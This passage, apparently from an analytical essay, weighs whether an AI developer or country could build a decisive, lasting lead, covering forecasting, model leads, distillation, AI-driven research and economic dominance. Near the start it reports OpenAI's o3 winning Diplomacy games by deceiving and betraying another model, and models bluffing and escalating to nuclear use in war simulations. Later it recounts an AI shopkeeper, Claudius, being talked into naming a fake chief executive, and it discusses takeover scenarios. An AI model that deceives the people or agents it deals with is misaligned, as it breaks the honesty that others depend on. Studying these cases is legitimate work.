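General models have since played the game without special training. In 2025 the media company Every ran games between leading models, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving the others. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed it. Claude's honesty was a weakness in that game, but it would be an advantage in a business that deals with the same suppliers and customers every year.

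In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led an imaginary state and could announce one action while secretly taking another. The models tried to work out what their opponents believed and often bluffed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

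This reasoning is impressive, but it is little evidence that a government would do better by following the advice. No human teams played the same crises for comparison, and the imaginary states had no voters, allies or generals who might refuse an order. Payne's choice of deadline also completely changed one model's behaviour, so a ministry could get opposite advice on the same crisis by describing it differently.

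### When a better forecast pays

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to build an $80 million factory for a new product. There is a one-in-four chance of a boom, in which the product would bring in $200 million, split equally if both companies build. Otherwise the product would earn nothing.

Without a forecast, neither company should build, because even a company with no competitor would spend $80 million for an expected return of $50 million, a quarter of $200 million. Now suppose an AI model can predict perfectly whether there will be a boom.

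| Who has the forecast | A's average profit | B's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | $0 | $0 |
| Only A | $30 million | $0 |
| Both | $5 million | $5 million |
| Only A, but B sees A building and copies it in time | $5 million | $5 million |
| Only A, but A can't build in time | $0 | $0 |

When only A has the forecast, it makes $120 million in a boom, which happens one time in four, so it averages $30 million. When both have the forecast, each receives $100 million in a boom and pays $80 million for a factory, leaving a profit of $20 million and an average of $5 million. Their combined average is only $10 million, less than A would make alone, because they build two factories to serve the same customers.

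The fourth row is a particular problem for strategy because large commitments are hard to hide. Rivals can infer what a company expects when it starts building a factory, whereas a trader can buy shares quietly. The last row leaves out the cost of the forecast, and A would lose money once that is included. A's best option might be to sell the forecast to a company that could build in time and could pay up to $30 million for it.

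The forecast is useful even if it is imperfect. If only A has it, and it is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a boom, it is worth $21 million to A. At 80% accuracy it is worth $12 million, and at 70% only $3 million. A small lead in accuracy can therefore be worth a lot, but only while competitors have nothing similar.

Kodak had a good forecast but couldn't make much use of it. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and in a 1981 internal study the company estimated that it had about ten years before digital photography threatened film. Kodak's factories, staff and profits depended on film, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

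Governments have the same problem with higher stakes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government. A co-founder of Preseen, another start-up, told the newspaper he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. Such systems would be most dangerous where a government can act quickly and secretly, for example by buying up a scarce material or timing a military exercise. The danger would be smaller where a country needs years to build ships or factories, because its rivals could watch and respond.

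### Thousands of analysts

Today's models may be a poor guide to what a developer could do with a much better one. A company board or ministry has a small staff, looks at a few options and rarely has time to revisit old assumptions. A developer could run thousands of copies of its best model day and night. Some could study each competitor's hiring, patents and shipments, while others looked for flaws in the developer's own plans. If a rival did something unexpected, the developer could have a revised plan within an hour.

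Forecasting already gives a small example of this. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that a model can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week.

But a thousand copies of one model are not like a thousand independent experts, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* analysts each make a forecast and the company averages them, then

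error of the average = error of one analyst × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the analysts' errors. With 1,000 analysts whose errors are unrelated, the error falls to about 3% of its original size. It falls only to 71% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 95% with 0.9. In the Kickstarter study, rankings from most versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. These are correlations between rankings rather than errors, so they only hint at how correlated the errors are. Combining all the models in that study gave a worse ranking than using the best one alone. A company gains more from copies that find different information than from copies that vote on the same question.

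Some of the most important information can't be bought. A competitor's board may not have decided what to do, or may have discussed it only in private. More analysts can list the possible decisions and estimate how likely each one is, but they can't find out what the board will do if it hasn't decided.

Luck also matters more in strategy than in trading, because there are so few decisions. Suppose one company gets each big decision right 60% of the time and its rival 50% of the time, and each makes five. The better strategist gets more decisions right than its rival only about half the time. They tie 24% of the time, and the rival gets more right 26% of the time. The better strategist would want to avoid staking everything on one decision, because skill counts for more over many decisions, but a rival that was falling behind might prefer the gamble.

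Someone with authority also has to accept the advice. Stalin received repeated warnings in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, and dismissed them. A chief executive who distrusts the model may ignore it when it disagrees with everyone else, which is when good advice would help most. Once the advice is accepted, staff still have to carry out the plan, and a minister may need money from parliament and support from allies.

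A developer could avoid some of these delays by letting the model make decisions itself. Csaszar and colleagues note that Sam Altman said in 2025 that an AI would someday "clearly" run OpenAI much better than he does. But if a model has real authority, competitors could try to deceive it instead of outplanning it. In Anthropic's shop, employees voted on a name for the AI chief executive, and one, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

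## Do a leader's gains grow faster than rivals can catch up?

A developer that used its model well might end the year with better chips, better plans and more money, but its rivals would also have better models by then. Persistence, the fourth step of the argument, requires the developer to turn its gains into an even better model before its rivals catch up. Better chip designs can help it do this, but only as fast as factories can make the chips. The fastest and best-documented feedback comes from developers using their models to do AI research.

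### What makes the best competitor pull away

Four days after inventing UberTool, Hanson asked more generally how far ahead the best firm will be when several compete to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone. If the best firm will be very far ahead, each firm has to worry that this round will be its last. Hanson lists 15 factors that bear on the size of the lead in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

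| Effect on the leader's margin | Factors |
|---|---|
| Tend to widen it | Unequal resources; cumulative advantage (past wins help a firm win again); resources that are cheap to grab and defend; long or expensive work before anyone judges the results; lumpy design (quality depends on a few crucial choices); laws that stop firms sharing; customers who care a lot about quality; network effects (users want what other users have) |
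| Tend to narrow it | Interdependence (firms need things from each other); information leaks; shared standards; antitrust law; firms that own parts of each other; many separate niches |
| Mixed | More competitors, which puts the best firm less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average |

Hanson thought leaders' advantage over their rivals had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but when farming and industry arose, success varied much less among competitors. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

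Yudkowsky agreed with the factors in Hanson's first version and suggested others, many of which Hanson then added to the list. Yudkowsky's suggestions included recursivity (his explanation for Engelbart's failure), differences in how competitors are built, how ambitious they are, and whether they can make binding agreements to share the proceeds. He also pointed out that when one competitor uses something, others may be unable to use it. For example, an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then keep other AIs off them, whereas many firms can use the same good design.

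Several of the factors that narrow a lead are strong today. AI developers train similar networks on similar chips and compare them on the same benchmarks. They also depend on one another. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, so Google gains when Anthropic does well. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models. It also reports that corporate technology teams avoid long commitments to any one model. Network effects can't be very strong if customers are this ready to leave.

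Resources and cumulative advantage favour the leaders, because very few companies can afford the largest training runs. Design has also advanced in a large step at least once. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. An insight like this could have put one company far ahead, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months later.

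### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

A model stays on top for seven weeks, but a company can stay there longer by replacing its own model with a better one. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's published scores from the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026. By then, Anthropic's best model was only 0.3 points behind, and each score was uncertain by several points.

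The commercial lead changed hands too. Axios describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the company to beat. By the following spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, even though OpenAI's models had the higher scores.

Open-weight models are a different kind of follower, and they matter to any developer hoping to sell a model or keep the model's abilities to itself. Their developers publish the numbers inside them, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. To measure how far behind these models are, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and looked for the date when a closed model first reached the same score. Barry separately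 estimated the gap in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, with American ones.

| Follower | Period | Time behind the best closed or American model |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight model (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
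| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight model on computer security (Barry) | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese model (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The true lags may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. These comparisons also leave out models that leading developers have built but not released. If a company had a model for three months before releasing it, the follower's real lag is three months longer than the gap between release dates.

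The lag may also be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed its releases. The nine-month figure is a guess about the future, and a few days later Raschka put Kimi's lag at only about three months.

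### The leaders that nobody would catch

TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion and build a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. In its fundraising document, Anthropic gave investors an argument very like the one for persistence. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

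The prediction is literally about 2027 and later, so it could still come true, but there was little sign of it by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the best models of the year, and Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score 64 days after Fable's release. Anthropic's own history also fits the prediction poorly, because the company was behind OpenAI in 2023 and had to catch up.

A weaker version of the claim, that a small group of developers will stay ahead, has held up so far, while the prediction of a single winner has not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns at the top of Epoch's index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has come from the United States. Newcomers have found it easy to get within a few months of the leaders but very hard to pass them.

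### How followers catch up

A follower can copy some of a leader's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the leader's model. This gives the follower millions of worked examples that would be very expensive to produce by hand, though it doesn't reveal the leader's model weights or training methods. The best examples include the reasoning as well as the answer, which is one reason developers now hide much of what their models write while thinking.

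Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit distillation for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese developers deny this. Anthropic described stronger defences in October. If rivals fall further behind after such defences spread, that would suggest distillation had been important, but the chip restrictions came at about the same time and would also widen the gap.

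A follower can only distill a model it can use. A developer can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but if it sells access, it has to tell a rival's questions apart from a customer's.

Ideas also spread through publications and people. Google published the Transformer, and other developers adopted it. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, which helped developers that were further behind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Many of the leading developers are based in California, which doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees who leave can't legally take files, but they remember which experiments failed.

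In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems while he was working with Chinese start-ups. Stealing a finished model would help a rival more than stealing documents, because the rival would immediately have the leader's model. But it would still need chips to run the model and staff to improve it.

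A follower can also learn a lot from knowing that something works. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it hid their reasoning and most details of their training, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that the results kept improving as the models spent longer thinking. Competitors then knew the idea was worth a large budget. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later. A developer that wanted to prevent this would have to hide the model's existence as well as its design, which is hard if it is using the model to win customers or raise money.

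### AI that helps to build AI

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. A model can write most of the code without saving much time if the code is routine, or if people spend longer checking it. Anthropic also used its own models to judge which work Claude led.

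Anthropic's tests on training code come closer to measuring speed. The company gives each new model a small program that trains a language model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made the program about 3 times as fast on average. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 made it about 16 times as fast. That is rapid progress, but the program starts with plenty of room for improvement. Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code for training Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's improvement saved only 1% of the training time.

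OpenAI has also measured its own research. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished tasks by themselves.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
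| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The results also depend heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

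OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. When the company asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A team willing to make this trade thinks it can do as much with agents and 70 machines as with 100 machines and no agents. It therefore values the agents about as much as a 43% increase in computing power, though the question was hypothetical.

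People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes what researchers told OpenAI about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety still credited people with all the ideas they named.

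The best models don't seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, as they should be if all this help had doubled the pace of progress. Epoch's trend is a straight line of 14 points a year starting in September 2024, before agents wrote much of anyone's code. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the rise on OpenAI's own version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch's figure, while a doubling would be 28 points a year. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its own pace either.

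This evidence has some weaknesses. Research done with the agents of October 2026 will mostly affect the models of 2027. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without the agents, so they could have made a real contribution even though the pace stayed steady. Nobody knows whether a point on the index represents as much progress at 160 as at 140. But OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace probably wouldn't keep up with its figures on coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

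Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loops by which AI improves AI were not yet self-sustaining. A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a developer makes one unit of improvement to its model, and the better model helps it find another *r* units. Those help it find *r* × *r* more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

total improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

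With *r* at 0.3, one unit eventually becomes 1.4, and with *r* at 0.8 it becomes 5, so a developer can get real help from its own models for years without a runaway lead. Small increases in *r* are still a reason for concern, because raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total. If *r* is 1 or more, the rounds of improvement never shrink, and progress continues until something else runs out, such as chips.

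### The same lag and a bigger gap

Suppose that AI does start to speed up research a great deal. It may seem obvious that the leader would then get further and further ahead, but "further ahead" can mean two things. The time lag is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is the difference between the two models today. While the follower's pace stays the same, they are related by

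capability gap = follower's pace × time lag

If the leader gains 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026, which fits its stricter estimate of a six-month lag quite well.

Imagine two developers whose models each improve by one point a month, with the follower four months behind. A model that scores 100 is good enough at research to double its developer's pace. The leader reaches 100 in month 0. If it keeps the model to itself, the follower doesn't speed up until its own model reaches 100. If it sells the model at once, both developers speed up in month 0.

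| Month | Leader | Follower, if the leader keeps the model | Gap and lag | Follower, if the leader sells it | Gap and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 points, 4 months | 96 | 4 points, 2 months |
| 2 | 104 | 98 | 6 points, 4 months | 100 | 4 points, 2 months |
| 4 | 108 | 100 | 8 points, 4 months | 104 | 4 points, 2 months |
| 8 | 116 | 108 | 8 points, 4 months | 112 | 4 points, 2 months |

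Faster progress doesn't lengthen the leader's head start, whether the leader keeps the model to itself or sells it. If it keeps the model, the time lag stays at four months while the capability gap doubles. If it sells the model, the gap stays at four points and the lag falls to two months.

Developers are currently somewhere in between, using a model themselves for a while and then selling it. If the leader waited two months before selling, the gap would settle at six points and the lag at three months. A developer can also refuse to sell to its closest competitors, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

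Whether the gap or the lag matters more to the leader depends on what it is doing. A trader benefits from the gap, since a much better prediction earns more on every trade until rivals can match it. A company trying to build a product before anyone can copy it needs time, and a wider gap does not by itself lengthen a four-month lag. However, if AI also lets the company build products twice as fast, the company can do twice as much in those four months.

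The example assumes that the follower gets the same boost from reaching 100 as the leader did. That may be wrong, because automated research needs a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, or almost $900,000 a year. Suppose the follower has fewer chips, so that reaching 100 raises its pace by only half. By month 16 the leader would be at 132 and the follower at 118. The follower would be 14 points and more than nine months behind, and the gap would still be growing on both measures.

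A faster pace is not enough to make a lead last, because the leader also has to get more out of the same ability than its followers do. The most likely reason it would is that it has more computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have enormous amounts, so a runaway lead among them is less likely. Chinese developers have much less, so they are the followers most likely to fall behind in this way.

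### Could a short lead be enough?

Even a lead of a few months might be decisive if everything moved fast enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many groups advancing together. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

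Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighter planes could defeat almost any number of planes built 30 years earlier. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years before. No country conquered the world, because none was ever 30 years ahead of the rest. But if history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead, and if it ran 100 times faster, about four months would be enough.

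A project could get such a lead while producing only a small share of the world's ideas. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all public ideas plus any it has kept secret. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, while the leading project keeps 12 secret and the second-best keeps 10. After five years, the leader can use 560 ideas and the runner-up 550, and the gap grows by two ideas a year.

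Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep its secrets for long enough. Spies and leaks depend on people, so he didn't expect them to become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also thought the leader could survive without sales for about five years. DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

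In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the review's example, the leader is ten ideas ahead and the runner-up gains about 110 ideas a year, so the runner-up is roughly a month behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the runner-up can gain ten ideas in about three days, and the leader has to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay a month ahead.

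He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table shows the same result when the leader keeps its model. He then supposed that 90% of the leader's progress came from public ideas, which act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance would grow slightly, but the lead in time would shrink dramatically.

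The review doesn't rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo thought a company would probably gain one if it was doing 30% of the important research at the start of several years of rapid progress. He also noted that Christiano found it plausible for a major country to pull far ahead, though not for a company. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a leader's progress comes from its own work. Leading developers publish less than they used to, which increases that share. But if several of them automate research at about the same time, rivals will match each one's private progress.

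The other objection to Kokotajlo's plan is that hoarding deprives a project of revenue. In a fast-growing AI economy, companies that sell their technology can reinvest the income, while a secretive project depends on investors whose money buys a smaller share of the world's computers each year. Suppose secret methods make a project three times as productive per dollar as a competitor with the same budget. If the competitor's budget then doubles every year while the project's stays flat, the competitor will match its research output after about 19 months.

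Investors could make up the difference for a while. OpenAI's losses in 2026 were more than ten times as large as DeepMind's had been, and investors still funded it, though it had billions of dollars in sales. A government could support a secret project for longer, because it can tax the companies that are growing.

A developer can also avoid the choice by renting out its models while keeping its methods secret, as the leading developers do now. The revenue pays for more computing power, so they avoid the shortage Kokotajlo's critics describe. But renting out models also gives rivals answers to learn from, a research tool and proof of what is possible.

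## Could one company or country become dominant?

"Dominance" can mean at least three things. A company can have a large share of one market, as Google has for many years with about 90% of internet searches. A company can also have power over many industries at once, so that carmakers, banks and hospitals either depend on it or lose to it. And a country can be strong enough to get its way even if all other states joined forces against it.

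Each of these kinds of dominance requires more than the one before. A developer can win a market by making a better product and keeping its customers. To have power over many industries, it also needs the factories, licences and staff that each one uses, or a model that the existing firms can't do without. To gain superiority over other states, a country needs a decisive share of the world's weapons or output, and it has to survive whatever those states do to stop it. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

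Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year would have to grow more than 800-fold to equal half of the world's economic output.

### Growth that speeds itself up

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes how a country could achieve superiority without conquering anyone. Its economy would keep growing until all the others were tiny by comparison. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he sets aside the question of whether other countries would use force to stop the leader's growth.

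Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this, provided that machines can do physical work as well as mental work. A country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers today. If machines did all the work, it could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more machines. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He uses this equation:

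*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*<sub>0</sub> × *t*)

*Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly size increases growth. At any moment, the economy's yearly growth rate is *k* times its size. If *k* is 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and one of size 1 at 1%. After 40 years, the larger has reached 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 10, and the smaller 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

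| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 96% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before energy, materials or something else runs short. Davidson notes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that output could one day double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

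### Why half of world output matters

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is trade. Countries that trade freely share machines, materials and customers, so each country's growth depends on the size of the whole group. Suppose the world has one economy of size 2 and three of size 1. The largest would outgrow each of the others if each grew on its own. But if the three smaller ones traded with one another and grew like a single economy of size 3, they would reach a combined size of 30 after 30 years, while the largest would reach 5.

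Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off and still outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter. He thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (The American share would be 73% if American output, rather than its share, grew eightfold while everyone else's output stayed the same.) China might pass half instead, especially if building superintelligence requires a huge expansion of industry. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could start as a bloc.

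Most estimates of AI's economic effects are far too small to give one country half of world output. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI raises output by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. If the highest forecast came true for the United States and the rest of the world gained nothing, the American share of world output would rise only from 25% to 33%. For that share to reach half, American output would have to triple while the rest of the world's did not grow.

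The council argues that investment in AI has already ruled out the lowest forecasts, since it added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That conclusion seems premature, because the forecasts are mainly about productivity, and building a data centre counts towards output straight away, whether or not it ever makes anybody more productive.

The report also cites a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, in which machines do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. At that rate, American output would triple in about three years. A technology that replaced workers altogether could therefore take the United States to half of world output quickly, provided that other countries didn't have it too. One that was very useful but didn't replace workers would leave it well short of that. The council largely leaves AGI out of its analysis.

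Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. An advanced chip depends on machines, chemicals and know-how from several continents, and the United States would have a hard time rediscovering what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its majority. Its recovery would take almost 48 years at today's pace of growth, but only about 19 months if output doubled every year. The leader might avoid the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by threatening to cut off trade to get better terms.

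Davidson is not convinced by this objection, but his answer assumes that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else combined produces 40. If the leader depends more on imports, its output might fall to 20 while theirs falls to 30. It would then no longer have a majority, and it would lose the contest it had started.

### Copying the leader

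The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology diffuses from leaders to followers. The leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can buy the product, take it apart and learn how to make it. Japan and China had decades of rapid growth partly because they could adopt existing technologies.

A country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop other countries from using its AI to grow too, but its own companies would want to sell it abroad. Suppose that American developers have the best AI. They can sell a lot of cognitive work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. The developers would make a lot of money by selling AI to German manufacturers, for example, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build robots in German factories. Competition between the developers would push down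 their prices, so the manufacturers might keep most of the gain. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax the proceeds.

The American government could ban such sales, but this would cost its own companies a fortune and might send their customers to Chinese developers. Many Americans would also find it repugnant to shut friendly democracies out of trade in order to dominate them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips and outgrow authoritarian countries together.

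Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the essay. As in his 2019 argument about spies and leaks, he expected copying to stay at human speed, so a new product would be obsolete before foreign engineers could make their own version. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should speed up at least as much as inventing one.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo pictured a leader with superhuman AI and followers with human engineers, or with AI that was six months older. Davidson granted that a six-month gap might then be too wide for the followers to close by taking products apart. But he expected them to get AI about as good once the burst of software progress ended. If the new factories and robots took many more years to spread, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap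 with the software boom, so the leader would already have most of the industry that mattered by the time followers had good enough AI.

Davidson's last objection is that forming a dominant bloc sets a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its citizens from splitting off, or a bloc that shares an ideology such as democracy. The reply about ideology seems weaker, because a small ally would be helping to build a world in which it could be the next to be left behind, with nobody outside the bloc to turn to.

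If a country did pull ahead, it might use space to make the lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of technology, others can catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it keeps its advantage even when everyone has the same technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of that energy, since other countries would see what was happening and could claim a share themselves.

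### Inventing AI and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book that a country's power depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how well it spreads new technologies through its economy (summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025). Electricity, for instance, did little for productivity until thousands of firms had rebuilt their factories around it. On this view, the contest over AI is more like a decades-long marathon than a sprint.

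According to Meacci's (2025) review, Ding's *Technology and the rise of great powers* draws its examples from three industrial revolutions. In the second, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers, used machine tools across far more industries, and became the largest industrial power. A century later, Japan led in important parts of electronics, but American firms made wider use of computers.

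Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that measures of how well a country spreads technology can predict its long-term growth better than measures of how much it invents. The path from an invention to higher productivity is long and uncertain, so a country can invent something first and still gain little from it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed why China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. If he is right, a Chinese developer could match the best American model and China could still gain less than the United States.

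The Council of Economic Advisers reports figures showing that a country's position can differ widely between investing in AI, building it and using it. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although China's public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The United States also had about 74% of the computing power in a large international dataset, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The gap between models was small. Microsoft found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the United States. Americans accounted for just 19% of the traffic to ChatGPT.

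Ding's theory rests on a few cases, all involving technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI system that could retrain staff, rewrite old software and run the new machinery might spread much faster, and a shortage of engineers would matter less. His theory explains which country becomes richer over several decades, but a country could lose a war long before then.

Ding's and Davidson's arguments together imply that a country seeking dominance would have to get AI into the hands of millions of its own workers and firms while keeping foreign firms from learning to do the same. That would be difficult, since many of the domestic firms have branches, customers and suppliers abroad.

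### Could one company outgrow everyone?

In an appendix to his essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world and calls this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, use its lead to attract investors, and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulations or sabotage its rivals.

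With that monopoly, the company would control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but it would still need physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year could buy only a small part of it. To get more than that, the company would have to build robots and factories that could build more of themselves.

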